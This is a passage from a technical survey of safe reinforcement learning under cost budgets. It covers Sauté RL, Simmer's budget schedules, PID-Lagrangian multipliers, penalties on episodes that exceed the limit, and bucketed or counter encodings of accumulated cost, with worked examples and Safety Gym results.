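Other methods achieve the same flexibility in different ways. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method with bounds on how far it can exceed limits not seen in training, but the method needs more computation than Lagrangian methods. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes, with a target cost as input. In its experiments, a simpler policy that imitated the data and received the limit as an extra input failed to extrapolate to limits above the highest cost in the recordings. Depending on the task, either its cost rose sharply or its reward dropped.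 According to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods that learn from recorded data still train for one limit at a time.

### Several constraints, more data and unsafe training

Sootla and colleagues tested only one constraint at a time and expect the reshaped reward to cause difficulties with several. One difficulty is that if the flat penalty applies as soon as any budget runs out, the agent then has no reason to protect the others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this by giving each type of cost its own remaining budget, critic and multiplier. On CarGoal2, a harder version of the car task, they tracked hazards, contact with vases and the speed of moved vases separately. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while their agent with a single combined budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Separate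 budgets can therefore work, at least without the flat penalty.

Each constraint also adds a dimension to the state, and the agent has to learn how to act at each level of remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues accept that a Lagrangian method may therefore need less data. If the cost function is known, the update of z is known too, and they suggest exploiting this. For example, a step recorded with a cost of 2 as z fell from 7 to 5 can also be used as a step in which z falls from 4 to 2.

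Finally, Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. The agent has to exceed the budget and incur the penalty before it can learn to avoid it. This is harmless in a simulator but a serious obstacle for a physical robot. Simmer, a follow-up method by some of the same researchers, addresses this by changing the budget during training.

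## Accumulated cost under average-cost constraints: Simmer and reward penalties

Sauté RL gives the agent its remaining budget as an input because a policy may need it when the cost limit applies to every episode. A limit on average cost doesn't require this input, at least in theory, because a memoryless policy can match the expected reward and cost of any other policy. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) still argue in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that the input is "often crucial" for average limits. Their method, Simmer, adds the remaining budget z as an input to Lagrangian algorithms and gradually raises the budget during training.

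Simmer updates z the same way Sauté RL does. The policy becomes π(a | s, z), and the average limit becomes a requirement that the average value of z at the end of an episode be at least zero. For average limits, Simmer uses only the usual multiplier and adds no extra penalty for exceeding the cost budget, so these experiments come closer than Sauté RL's to isolating the effect of giving z to the policy as an input.

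### A crossing where the past seems to matter

The argument for giving the agent its accumulated cost as an input relies mainly on a drawing. A robot must pass through a hazardous area to reach its goal, and it incurs cost while inside. Two safe paths, one green and one blue, cross in the middle of the area. A robot that switches from the green path to the blue one exceeds its budget, so at the crossing it needs to know which path it arrived on.

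Suppose, for example, that the green path costs 4 before the crossing and 1 after it, the blue path costs 1 before and 4 after, and the budget is 5. A robot that always takes the same path needs no memory, because it has always spent the same amount when it reaches the crossing. If the robot instead starts on each path half the time, a memoryless policy can leave on each path half the time. The total cost is then 2, 5, 5 or 8 with equal probability, which averages 5. A robot that knows z can stay on its path and spend exactly 5 every time. Both policies meet the budget on average, but only the one with memory stays within it in every episode.

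So the example supports the input for hard limits, which was already clear. Milosevic and colleagues prove their result about exact budgets with a similar two-stage problem, in which two histories lead to the same state but only one leaves enough budget for the risky action. Sootla and colleagues also cite optimal control theory for deterministic systems. In those systems, a deterministic policy produces the same episode every time from a given start, so a limit on the average is equivalent to a limit on every episode. They also cite work on random diffusions in which the optimal policy depends on z, but that doesn't rule out an equally good memoryless policy.

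### How PID-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier

Simmer's experiments with average limits build on Lagrangian PPO and a stronger variant, PID-Lagrangian. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) developed PID-Lagrangian in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* because the ordinary multiplier tends to make cost oscillate around the limit. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, and average cost falls from 35 to 30 to 25 over three updates. The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.15, and stays there. Because it is at its highest when the agent has stopped exceeding the limit, the policy keeps cutting cost below the limit. The multiplier then slowly falls, and cost climbs again.

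PID-Lagrangian computes the multiplier from three terms. With C as the current average cost, it sets

I ← max(0, I + C − d),

λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_previous)).

The K_I term is the ordinary rule. The K_P term responds to the current violation, and the K_D term responds to rising cost, even before it reaches the limit. In the example above, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0, the multiplier is 1.10, then 0.65, then 0.15, so it is now largest when the violation is largest.

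Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym. On a task with a four-legged robot and a limit of 50, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. A large K_I alone also stops the oscillation, but the multiplier then swings between extremes and returns are lower.

The PID baseline in Simmer probably has memory. Simmer uses the PID-Lagrangian code with default settings unless stated otherwise, and the policy network in that code includes an LSTM, a layer that carries information forward from earlier steps. The baseline receives no cost input, but it can sense hazards and could learn to keep a rough tally of accumulated cost.

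### Raising the budget during training

Sootla and colleagues noticed that training with a small budget usually produced smaller bursts of cost. They suspect that a policy quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions when the budget is strict. Simmer therefore starts with a strict budget and raises it to the target. At each epoch (one round of data collection and learning), z starts at the current budget, so the policy can tell which budget applies. The method assumes that the agent can solve the task under every budget it uses.

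A fixed schedule can't respond when the agent starts exceeding its budget. Ideally, the algorithm would choose each budget change to minimise total violations of the target during training, but that is itself a hard decision problem, so Sootla and colleagues use two rules of thumb instead.

PI Simmer borrows from control engineering again, but it adjusts the budget where PID-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier. After each epoch it works through these steps:

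1. Subtract the observed cost from a reference budget that follows a preset schedule. Call the result the error, and smooth it over recent epochs.
2. Compute a proposed change: K times the smoothed error, plus K_i times the sum of recent smoothed errors.
3. Clip the change to a maximum size, and add it to the current budget.

Suppose the agent's cost exceeds a reference of 20 by 10 in each of three epochs. With the pendulum settings, K = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005, the proportional part is −0.1 and the summed part is −0.15, so the budget falls by 0.25 (ignoring smoothing and the correction below). If the agent's cost is below the reference, the budget rises.

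Clipping can cause wind-up, in which the sum keeps growing while the actual change is stuck at its maximum, and then takes a long time to come back down. PI Simmer corrects for this by feeding the difference between the clipped and unclipped change into the next update. In tests of different settings, large values of K_i made the budget swing aggressively and then saturated the controller, so it could not react to violations.

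Q Simmer needs no timetable, only a list of possible budgets. It treats the choice between them as a small reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which the state is the current budget and the actions are to lower it, keep it or raise it. The reward depends on how the agent's cost compares with the current budget, with a tolerance δ:

| Observed cost | Lower | Keep | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
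| Above the budget by at least δ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Within δ of the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Below the budget by at least δ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The scheduler keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action at each budget and updates it by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − l) Q(s, a) + l (r + max Q(s′, b)),

where l is the learning rate, s′ is the new budget and the maximum is over the next actions b. If the budget is 15, the cost is 19 and δ is 1, lowering the budget earns 2. With l = 0.05 and all estimates at zero, the estimate for lowering rises to 0.1, while trying to keep the budget would have moved that estimate to −0.05. The scheduler picks the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

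### Results with and without the schedule

Sootla and colleagues compare all three conditions under an average limit only on the pendulum swing-up task, using three seeds and identical settings throughout. Lagrangian PPO alone had trouble converging. With z as an input, it became stable and almost never violated the average limit. Adding the schedule reduced violations further, though at a budget of 35 the rate was about the same as with the input alone. They conclude that the PI and Q schedulers are unnecessary here. They also say that tuning could improve Lagrangian PPO without the input, so the size of the gap may depend as much on the default settings as on the input.

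The schedulers made more difference under a hard limit. On the same pendulum task, both considerably reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the budget compared with the baseline, Sauté PPO, which already has both the input and the penalty. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it also relied on a preset timetable. Neither scheduler removed the initial burst of violations.

The next task, static point goal, resembles the crossing-paths drawing because a large fixed hazard lies between a robot and its goal. Sootla and colleagues compared PID-Lagrangian with and without z, using three runs of each. The version with z trained more stably and found safer solutions. If the baseline did have an LSTM, this result is better evidence for including z than the pendulum result, because z helped even an agent with some memory.

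On the standard Safety Gym tasks, they compared PID-Lagrangian with the full version of Simmer, which has both the input and a schedule. The budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The table gives averages over the last 15 epochs of five runs, except for the cost rate, which covers all of training and is given as cost per 1,000-step episode. Each cell lists Simmer first, then plain PID-Lagrangian.

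| Task | Final return | Final cost | Cost per episode over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.24 / 26.23 | 24.64 / 25.55 | 17.7 / 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.36 / 10.50 | 24.37 / 23.98 | 18.3 / 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.27 / 10.50 | 25.93 / 23.55 | 17.7 / 22.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.97 / 27.46 | 25.31 / 22.68 | 17.8 / 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.93 / 1.09 | 25.95 / 24.98 | 18.1 / 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 8.01 / 6.74 | 17.60 / 19.41 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

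Simmer incurred about 20 to 30% less cost than the baseline during training. The budget schedule alone could explain nearly all of this reduction. If training spends equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average budget is 17.5, and an agent that simply meets its current limit will incur about that much. On five of the six tasks, Simmer's training cost was between 17.7 and 18.3. Simmer's final policies show no clear advantage. Their cost was higher than the baseline's on four tasks, and their return was lower on four, including CarGoal1, where it was 13% lower.

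These runs can't isolate the effect of the input z, because none used z with a fixed budget or the schedule without z. The two methods also used different proportional gains on three of the tasks (both Goal tasks and CarPush1).

The lower cost during training is still useful when accidents during training matter. With a strict early budget, an agent that overshoots a limit of 10 may still be under 25. However, the agent learns more slowly. The schedule changes every 200 epochs of 53,248 steps, so the agent takes about 32 million steps to reach its final budget. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) proposes the opposite order, starting with a large budget to encourage exploration. It then alternates between maximising reward and minimising cost while moving the budget towards the target.

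### Why an unnecessary input might still help

For any fixed multiplier λ, a Lagrangian agent maximises the total of r − λc. Since r − λc is an ordinary reward, the best action depends only on the current state and the time left. Cost already incurred doesn't affect that choice, so the agent has no reason to be more careful as z falls. If z helps, it must be because it makes learning easier, carries some other information, or interacts with a multiplier that keeps changing.

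The pendulum result best fits the explanation that z makes learning easier, since the plain algorithm failed to settle. Sootla and colleagues suggest that without z the agent learns of a violation only after the episode, while with z it can always see how close it is to one. This is only partly right for a Lagrangian method, because the critic receives every cost as it occurs and only the multiplier update requires the total.

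Another possible explanation is that z acts as a clock. An upright pole costs 0.5 per step in this task, so z falls steadily while the agent balances the pole. An agent that isn't given the time could use z to estimate how much of the episode is left. Sootla and colleagues didn't test a version that receives the time instead of z, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that adding z to their Lagrangian form of SAC barely changed return under an average limit. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports a much larger benefit from giving PPO-Lagrangian a related input, the state of an automaton that tracks progress towards a forbidden pattern of behaviour. On 6 of 12 Safety Gym tasks, the version with this input was at least as good on both reward and cost and strictly better on one of the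 two. It often reduced the cost rate, by amounts ranging from almost half to a factor of ten, though it did worse at the very start of training. This result may not carry over to z, because an automaton state shows which violation may come next and total past cost doesn't.

A different explanation is that z can stand in for the randomisation that memoryless policies sometimes need. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that the best randomised policy under an average limit can be computed efficiently, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. Trained policies often become nearly deterministic, and z lets such a policy change its behaviour partway through an episode. In the ten-step task with fixed costs and no clock, a deterministic memoryless agent must incur the cost at every step or never. With z, it can incur the cost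 five times and then stop, which earns as much reward as the best randomised policy.

A fixed multiplier still doesn't single out this solution, because z doesn't affect the net value of incurring a cost. Simmer's experiments don't measure how random the trained policies were, so they can't show whether agents found such solutions in practice.

Finally, z might reduce variation in cost between episodes. In the same task, incurring the cost with probability 1/2 at each step gives a standard deviation of 1.58, while an agent that always stops after incurring it five times has none. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers policies that use a running total of reward because its objectives depend on variance as well as the mean. A limit on average cost doesn't directly reward low variance, but steadier costs could still help by making the estimate of the average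 more accurate and therefore the multiplier steadier. With about 53 episodes per update, the estimated average is uncertain by about 4 if the standard deviation between episodes is 30, and by about 1.4 if it is 10.

There is a lot of variation in episode cost to reduce. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated trained policies on Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, Lagrangian SAC had an average cost of 48, and its worst 10% of episodes averaged 116. CPO averaged only 19, but its worst 10% averaged 139. They also tried the Sauté approach with four combinations of budget and penalty, but it didn't help. As the penalty grew stronger, return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130.

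That experiment changed the reward as well as the input, so it doesn't directly test z in a Lagrangian algorithm. It does make lower variance a doubtful general explanation, at least for navigation among many hazards. Easier learning has the most support of the four explanations, but it supports a weaker claim than Sootla and colleagues make: the input sometimes makes a good policy easier to find, but an average limit alone doesn't make the input necessary.

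### Penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit

However, the agent needs accumulated cost as an input if the reward depends on it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) creates this dependence by replacing the constraint with a reward penalty that applies only to episodes over the limit.

Let A be the accumulated cost before a step and c the cost of that step. The agent trains on one of three rewards:

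- r, if A + c ≤ d, so the episode is still within the limit.
- r − λ(A + c)/γᵗ, if this step takes the total above d.
- r − λc/γᵗ, if the total was already above d.

At the step that crosses the limit, the agent receives a penalty of λ times all the cost accumulated so far, including that step's. Each later step adds a penalty of λ times its own cost. Suppose the limit is 5, the accumulated cost is 4, and the last two steps of the episode cost 2 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the penalties for these steps are 6λ and 1λ, which add up to λ times the cost of the whole episode.

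| Penalty | First 4 units of cost | Step costing 2 | Step costing 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 4λ | 2λ | 1λ | 7λ |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 | 6λ | 1λ | 7λ |
| Jiang and colleagues, excess only | 0 | 1λ | 1λ | 2λ |

The Lagrangian penalty for an episode that stops at a cost of 4 would still be 4λ, while the other two penalties would be zero. Unlike Sauté RL, this method keeps the task reward after a violation and penalizes larger violations more, so the agent still has an incentive to limit further cost. It also handles several limits by using a separate accumulated cost and λ for each.

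The factor 1/γᵗ cancels the discounting of later rewards, so a violation counts equally whenever it happens. It can cause problems in long episodes because it grows with each step. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies a penalty at the end of 1,000 steps by about 23,000. It also makes the reward depend on the step number, which Jiang and colleagues don't include in the state, so strictly speaking the agent needs to observe the step number as well.

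### What the theorems say about λ

With λ = 0, the agent simply maximises reward. With an infinite λ, it solves the problem with a hard limit on every episode, provided some policy can meet that limit. The main theorem gives a finite λ that is large enough to satisfy the average limit. Write R* for the best reward without any limit, R_hard for the best reward under a hard limit, and M for the largest average cost that any policy can reach if episodes over the limit count as zero. Then the best policy for the penalised problem meets the average limit whenever

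λ ≥ (R* − R_hard) / (d − M).

The proof starts from the fact that the best policy under a hard limit never incurs a penalty, so the best policy for the penalised problem must score at least R_hard. Its reward before penalties is at most R*, so its average penalty is at most R* − R_hard. Dividing this by λ bounds the average cost from episodes over the limit, and the remaining episodes contribute at most M. If λ satisfies the inequality, the two parts total at most d.

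This guarantees that the policy is safe on average, but not that it is the best such policy. In the ten-step task with random costs and a limit of 5, R* is 10, R_hard is 8.77 and M is 4.38, so the theorem gives λ = 2. At that value, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 5 should stop, because taking the costly action again earns 1 and has an even chance of triggering a penalty of 12. The agent therefore earns 8.77, the same as under a hard limit. Taking the costly action at every step would earn 10 and still meet the average limit, so λ = 0 would have been enough. With fixed costs, the theorem gives no usable value, because an agent can accumulate a cost of exactly 5 in every episode, which makes M equal to d and the denominator zero.

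Jiang and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of limit:

- **Probability of overspending.** The chance of exceeding the budget is at most α if λ ≥ (R* − R_hard)/(αd). For α = 5% in the ten-step task, this gives about 4.9. If every episode over the limit pays the same total penalty, whatever its cost, the optimal policy also solves a problem with a limit on this probability.
- **Average overspend.** If the penalty covers only the excess over d, as in the last row of the table above, the optimal policy also solves a problem with a limit on the average overspend. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, although CVaR (conditional value at risk) usually means the average cost of the worst episodes.

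In both equivalence results, the limit depends on λ, and the theorems give only a range for it. Someone who wants a 5% chance of exceeding the cost budget still has to find the right λ by experiment.

In the later version of the work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues add a comparison with Lagrangian penalties. They argue that their method tends to produce lower cost at the same λ, so a Lagrangian method needs a larger λ to become safe. In their example, the cost limit is 4, two paths each earn a reward of 8 and cost 5, and a third earns 3 and costs 3. The agent must take each path at least 10% of the time. Their method switches to the safe path at λ = 1.1, and the Lagrangian method switches at λ = 2.6.

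Both penalties produce the same policy, with a reward of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8, but its own figures add up to 3.4). This policy is far from the best, since taking the high-cost paths half the time would give a reward of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4. Neither penalty produces this mix, because the agent switches abruptly from one extreme to the other as λ rises.

The advantage also doesn't hold in general. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, its cost is 10 with probability 5% and 1 otherwise, and the limit is 5. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian penalty averages 1.45, which is more than the reward, so the agent declines the action. The penalty on episodes over the limit averages 0.5, which is less than the reward, so that agent takes the action and exceeds the limit 5% of the time.

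### Experiments with Safe DQN and Safe SAC

Jiang and colleagues apply the penalty to two algorithms. Safe DQN changes only the input and reward of the deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the best. Safe SAC also filters actions. It adds each action's estimated future cost to the cost so far and considers only actions whose total stays within the limit.

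Their main test is GridWorld, an 8 × 8 grid with 18 pits. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, each step loses 1, and each pit adds a cost of 1 to 1.5. The cost limit is 2, which usually allows the agent one pit. Over five runs, both methods met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. A baseline based on Lyapunov functions, which turn the overall limit into a limit at each step, earned more reward, but its cost was over twice the limit. Another baseline, BVF, which estimates past cost with a backward value function, converged slowest and never met the limit.

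The results are more mixed on other tasks. In Puddle, where an agent must cross a square with a costly region in the middle, the limit was 8. Safe SAC beat the other methods on both reward and cost, but Safe DQN stayed within the limit by never reaching the goal. Safe DQN also failed at a motorway merging task, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the size of the enlarged state space. The 2024 version adds two Safety Gymnasium tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with a limit of 15. Safe SAC earned the highest reward within the limit on both. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, while two other policy-update methods, CUP and FOCOPS, met the limit with lower rewards.

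Neither version compares the method with ordinary Lagrangian SAC or PID-Lagrangian. The nearest baseline is WCSAC, a Lagrangian form of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, which Jiang and colleagues ran at a nearly risk-neutral setting. On a static Safety Gym task with a limit of 8, Safe SAC performed about as well as WCSAC. This doesn't show that penalising only the episodes over the limit works better than a good Lagrange multiplier.

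Jiang and colleagues also tested Augmented SAC, which has accumulated cost as an input but no penalty. In GridWorld, only the full method both met the limit and earned a high reward. On a motorway driving task, Augmented SAC was safe but too cautious. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding accumulated cost to the state isn't enough for limits on average cost. But Augmented SAC keeps the action filter, so the comparison only shows what the penalty adds when the agent already has both the input and the filter. The filter could also explain the caution, because it applies the limit to each episode's predicted total cost, which is stricter than limiting the average.

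### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

A Lagrangian multiplier can rise or fall, so a poor starting value does no lasting harm if the gains are reasonable. The method of Jiang and colleagues can only reduce λ, which starts at 2 in their GridWorld and motorway experiments. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm multiplies λ by 0.95, down to a floor of 0.1, if every episode stayed below the limit. A single episode that reaches the limit blocks the reduction, even if the average cost is far below it.

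This rule is cautious early on, but it can't correct a λ that is too small. In GridWorld, two pits incur a total cost of about 2.5. At λ = 2 the penalty is about 5, enough to justify a detour of up to five steps. At the floor of 0.1 the penalty is about 0.25, less than the reward lost by taking one extra step, and the algorithm can't raise λ if the agent starts taking the shortcut again.

In tests with fixed values of λ, the right penalty strength depended on the task. In GridWorld, λ = 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 was almost the same as no penalty. On the motorway task, λ = 1 worked well, but larger values made the agent behave more as it would under a hard limit, avoiding any violation at the expense of reward. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

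## Counters and indicator buckets

Sauté RL, Simmer and the penalties of Jiang and colleagues all represent accumulated cost in the network's input as a single real number. The agent often needs much less information. In the ten-step task with random costs, the right action is the same at every accumulated cost from 0 to 4 and changes only at 5. An input with a few discrete values could therefore be enough, if it changes value at the accumulated costs where the right action changes.

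### What the network receives

An integer counter holds the number of units of cost that the agent has incurred or has left. One-hot buckets divide the range of cost into intervals and give the network one indicator per interval, of which exactly one is 1. Cumulative threshold indicators switch on one after another as cost reaches each threshold, and then stay on. Here are the inputs for a budget of 5, with edges at 4 and 5:

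| Accumulated cost | Real number (share of budget left) | Counter (units left) | One-hot buckets (0 to 3, 4, 5 or more) | Threshold indicators (4 reached, 5 reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If costs are whole numbers, the counter and the real number differ only in scale. Choosing between a number and a set of indicators matters more.

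The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight. A real-valued input z with weight w contributes wz, so a small change in z has a small effect unless w is large. To switch from one action to another over a gap of 0.01, the network needs a slope about 100 times as steep as over a gap of 1, and it has to learn that slope in training. An indicator contributes either nothing or its whole weight, which makes sharp changes easy. However, the network can then respond to a change in cost only when the change crosses a bucket edge.

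The encodings also differ in how experience at one cost level affects behaviour at another. With a real number, every training step adjusts the same weight, so learning at a cost of 2 also changes behaviour at 3. This reduces the data needed when the same action is best at both levels, but hurts performance when it isn't. With one-hot buckets, each interval has its own weight, and an interval the agent has never reached keeps its random starting weight. With threshold indicators, the network at a cost of 5 adds the weights for "4 reached" and "5 reached", so the second weight only has to capture what changes between 4 and 5.

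One-hot buckets and threshold indicators can represent the same policies, because the indicator for "exactly 4" equals the indicator for "at least 4" minus the indicator for "at least 5". They differ only in how easily a network learns those policies.

### How much a misplaced edge costs

Suppose the agent in the ten-step task has no clock and receives a single indicator that switches on when the accumulated cost reaches 5. The agent pays until the indicator switches on and makes 8.77 payments on average, as many as when it receives the exact accumulated cost.

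If the indicator switches on at 4, the agent can't distinguish a cost of 4 from a cost of 5. Paying at 5 might exceed the budget, so it has to stop at 4. After k payments, it can still pay if at most three of them incurred a cost, which has the same probability as at most three heads in k coin tosses. Adding these probabilities for k = 0 to 9 gives 7.52 payments. The same calculation for other edges gives:

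| Cost at which the indicator switches on | Average number of payments |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 5.87 |
| 4 | 7.52 |
| 5 | 8.77 |
| 6 | 0 |

Setting the edge one unit too low loses 1.25 payments, whereas one unit too high, at 6, loses all of them. The agent then receives the same input at every cost from 0 to 5, so if it were willing to pay at all on that input, it would eventually pay at 5 and overspend.

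Giving the agent a clock recovers part of this loss. With the edge at 4, the agent can stop when the indicator switches on and then incur cost once more at the last step, because it knows that its cost is still exactly 4. It can do this in the 74.6% of episodes that have reached 4 by then, which raises the average to 8.27. With the edge at 6, a clock lets the agent incur cost five times, which is safe in any case.

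An indicator can also be enough for the policy but not for the critic. With five steps left, an agent that has incurred no cost will make five more payments, while an agent at a cost of 4 will make 1.94 on average. A critic that receives only a clock and the "5 reached" indicator assigns both the same value, so at least one estimate is wrong by 1.53 or more. PPO and TRPO use the critic's estimates to evaluate actions, so these errors make their updates noisier. Because the policy and critic are separate functions, a designer can give the critic the exact total and the policy only the indicator.

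### Edges that differ from state to state

A single edge works in the ten-step task because the task has only one state. In general, the minimal budget that an action needs to be safe differs from state to state. For binary damage (a cost of 0 or 1 at each step), where an integer counter is all the memory the agent needs, Castellano and colleagues compute the minimal budget k for an action a in state s with the recursion

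k(s, a) = max over s′ of [D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over every possible next state s′, and D is 1 if damage can occur during the transition to s′ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the recursion until k stops changing.

A robot with a budget of 5 encounters a shortcut with one step that may cause damage, and a passage with three such steps and no way back. For the passage, the recursion gives a minimal budget of 1 at the last step, 2 at the middle step and 3 at the entrance. The shortcut becomes unsafe when accumulated cost reaches 5, and the passage when it reaches 3. With only a "5 reached" indicator, the robot would have to avoid the passage entirely or risk entering it with too little budget. It needs bucket edges at both 3 and 5. In a large task, the minimal budgets may take every value up to the limit, and the buckets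 then amount to a full counter.

Accounting for reward can require more bucket edges. Suppose two steps remain, and each offers an optional action with a cost of 1. The first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 5. An agent with one unit of budget left can safely take the first action but should wait for the second. With two units left, it should take both. The set of safe actions at the first step changes at one unit and the best action changes at two, so minimal budgets alone don't locate all the useful edges.

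Minimal budgets are relatively easy to learn, because the recursion depends only on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues show that

N ≥ (1/μ) log(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state-action pair are enough to find every possible outcome with probability 1 − δ. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and μ is the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 1,430 samples per pair. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1.4 million. The bound also assumes a simulator that can start from any state, so it offers little help with rare accidents on a physical robot.

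### How quickly a table of costs grows

A method that stores a separate value for each combination of state and remaining budget soon needs a large table. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that costs and budgets are multiples of 1/m. With S states and d budgets of size B, the table has S(Bm)ᵈ entries. With 100 states and one budget of 25 in steps of 0.1, it has 25,000 entries. Adding a second identical budget increases this to 6.25 million.

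An action's cost depends on the state and the action but not on the remaining budget, so the agent can learn from one observed cost at every budget level and doesn't need separate experience for every entry. Chen and colleagues use this to improve a bound on regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. Applying a standard algorithm to the full table gives a bound that grows with the square root of (Bm)ᵈ, a factor of about 16 for the single budget above. Their bound depends on the number of budget levels only through a logarithm. The time needed to compute the policy still grows with the budget, and it grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

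McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require cost to stay within the budget at every step of every episode. This matters when costs can be negative, as with refuelling. Their table includes only totals the agent can reach through actions that can't immediately exceed the budget. The task's cost diversity is the largest number of different totals possible at any one step, and planning time and memory both grow in proportion to it.

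If every cost is 0 or 1, the total cost of an H-step episode can take at most H + 1 values. If the costs are arbitrary fractions, each subset of steps can have a different total, so there can be 2ᴴ totals. McMahan and Zhu tested tasks with fractional costs, in which the agent decides at each step whether to take an item with a random value and a random cost between 0 and 1. With 15 steps, there can be 32,768 totals, and their exact algorithm took about a minute.

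To shrink the table, the algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of ℓ and tracks the sum of the rounded costs. Rounding removes less than ℓ per step, so the true total exceeds the tracked total by less than Hℓ. Setting ℓ = ε/H therefore limits overspending to ε, and the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the exact limit. Running the algorithm with a budget of B − ε prevents overspending, but guarantees only the reward achievable with that smaller budget, which can be much lower. With two or more budgets, some slack is hard to avoid because even finding a policy that obeys them all is NP-hard.

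In tests with 10 to 50 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the budget, the version that allows overspending and the version that doesn't earned similar rewards, even in the worst of ten trials. This suggests that rounding lost little. The approximation also handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds. With a tolerance of 100%, it never took longer than 0.0008 seconds, but this speed is less impressive because the algorithm ignores cost at that tolerance. The budget was 100, so the paper's formula makes ℓ at least 1, and almost every cost rounds down to zero.

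In deep reinforcement learning, a wrapper can avoid accumulating rounding errors by keeping the exact total and bucketing only the result. After ten costs of 0.9, a counter that rounds each cost down to a whole number stays at 0, while the exact total of 9 falls in the right bucket. But the current bucket and the next cost no longer determine the next bucket. With unit-wide buckets, a cost of 0.9 raises a total of 3.0 to 3.9, which is in the same bucket, but raises a total of 3.2 to 4.1, which is in the next one. With McMahan and Zhu's rounding, the current tracked total and the next cost do determine the next tracked total, so the Bellman equation holds exactly for the rounded problem.

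### When a tiny difference in budget matters

Rounding can fail completely when the limit allows no slack. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent reaches a state with about b of its budget left and can choose between three actions:

| Action | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | b − ε | 0 |
| Second | b | 0.5 |
| Third | b + ε | 1 |

The best reward is 0.5 with exactly b left, 0 with slightly less, and 1 with ε more. Because ε can be smaller than the spacing of any grid, no fixed grid can separate these cases in every task. Chen and colleagues conclude that with continuous costs, the agent would need to estimate the full probability density of each cost, which would take infinitely many samples.

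They suggest two remedies. One is to tolerate a total overspend of δ, in which case a grid with spacing δ/H, which McMahan and Zhu also use, suffices. The other is to replace the hard limit with a penalty proportional to the overspend. If the penalty is κ per unit, the agent with b left can take the third action for a net reward of 1 − κε, and a tiny change in budget no longer causes a large change in value. The version of Jiang and colleagues' penalty that covers only the excess works this way, but Sauté RL's flat penalty still causes a jump in value.

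The example is difficult for every encoding. A smooth network with a real-valued input blurs the boundary between the actions. Buckets can produce a sharp boundary, but someone has to place it in advance, and in this example its position depends on the costs of the actions in the current state.

### Counters in deep reinforcement learning

*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents LICRA, a method for tasks in which acting has a high cost and doing nothing is often best. It trains one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether to carry it out. To limit the agent to n interventions per episode, LICRA adds a counter to the state that starts at n and falls by one with each intervention. As in Sauté RL, a large penalty replaces the reward once the counter is negative. Mguni and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation holds with the counter included in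 the state.

The penalty may be unnecessary in this case. An intervention uses exactly one unit, and this is known before the agent acts, so the program could block interventions when the counter reaches zero. That would enforce the cap in every episode, including during training.

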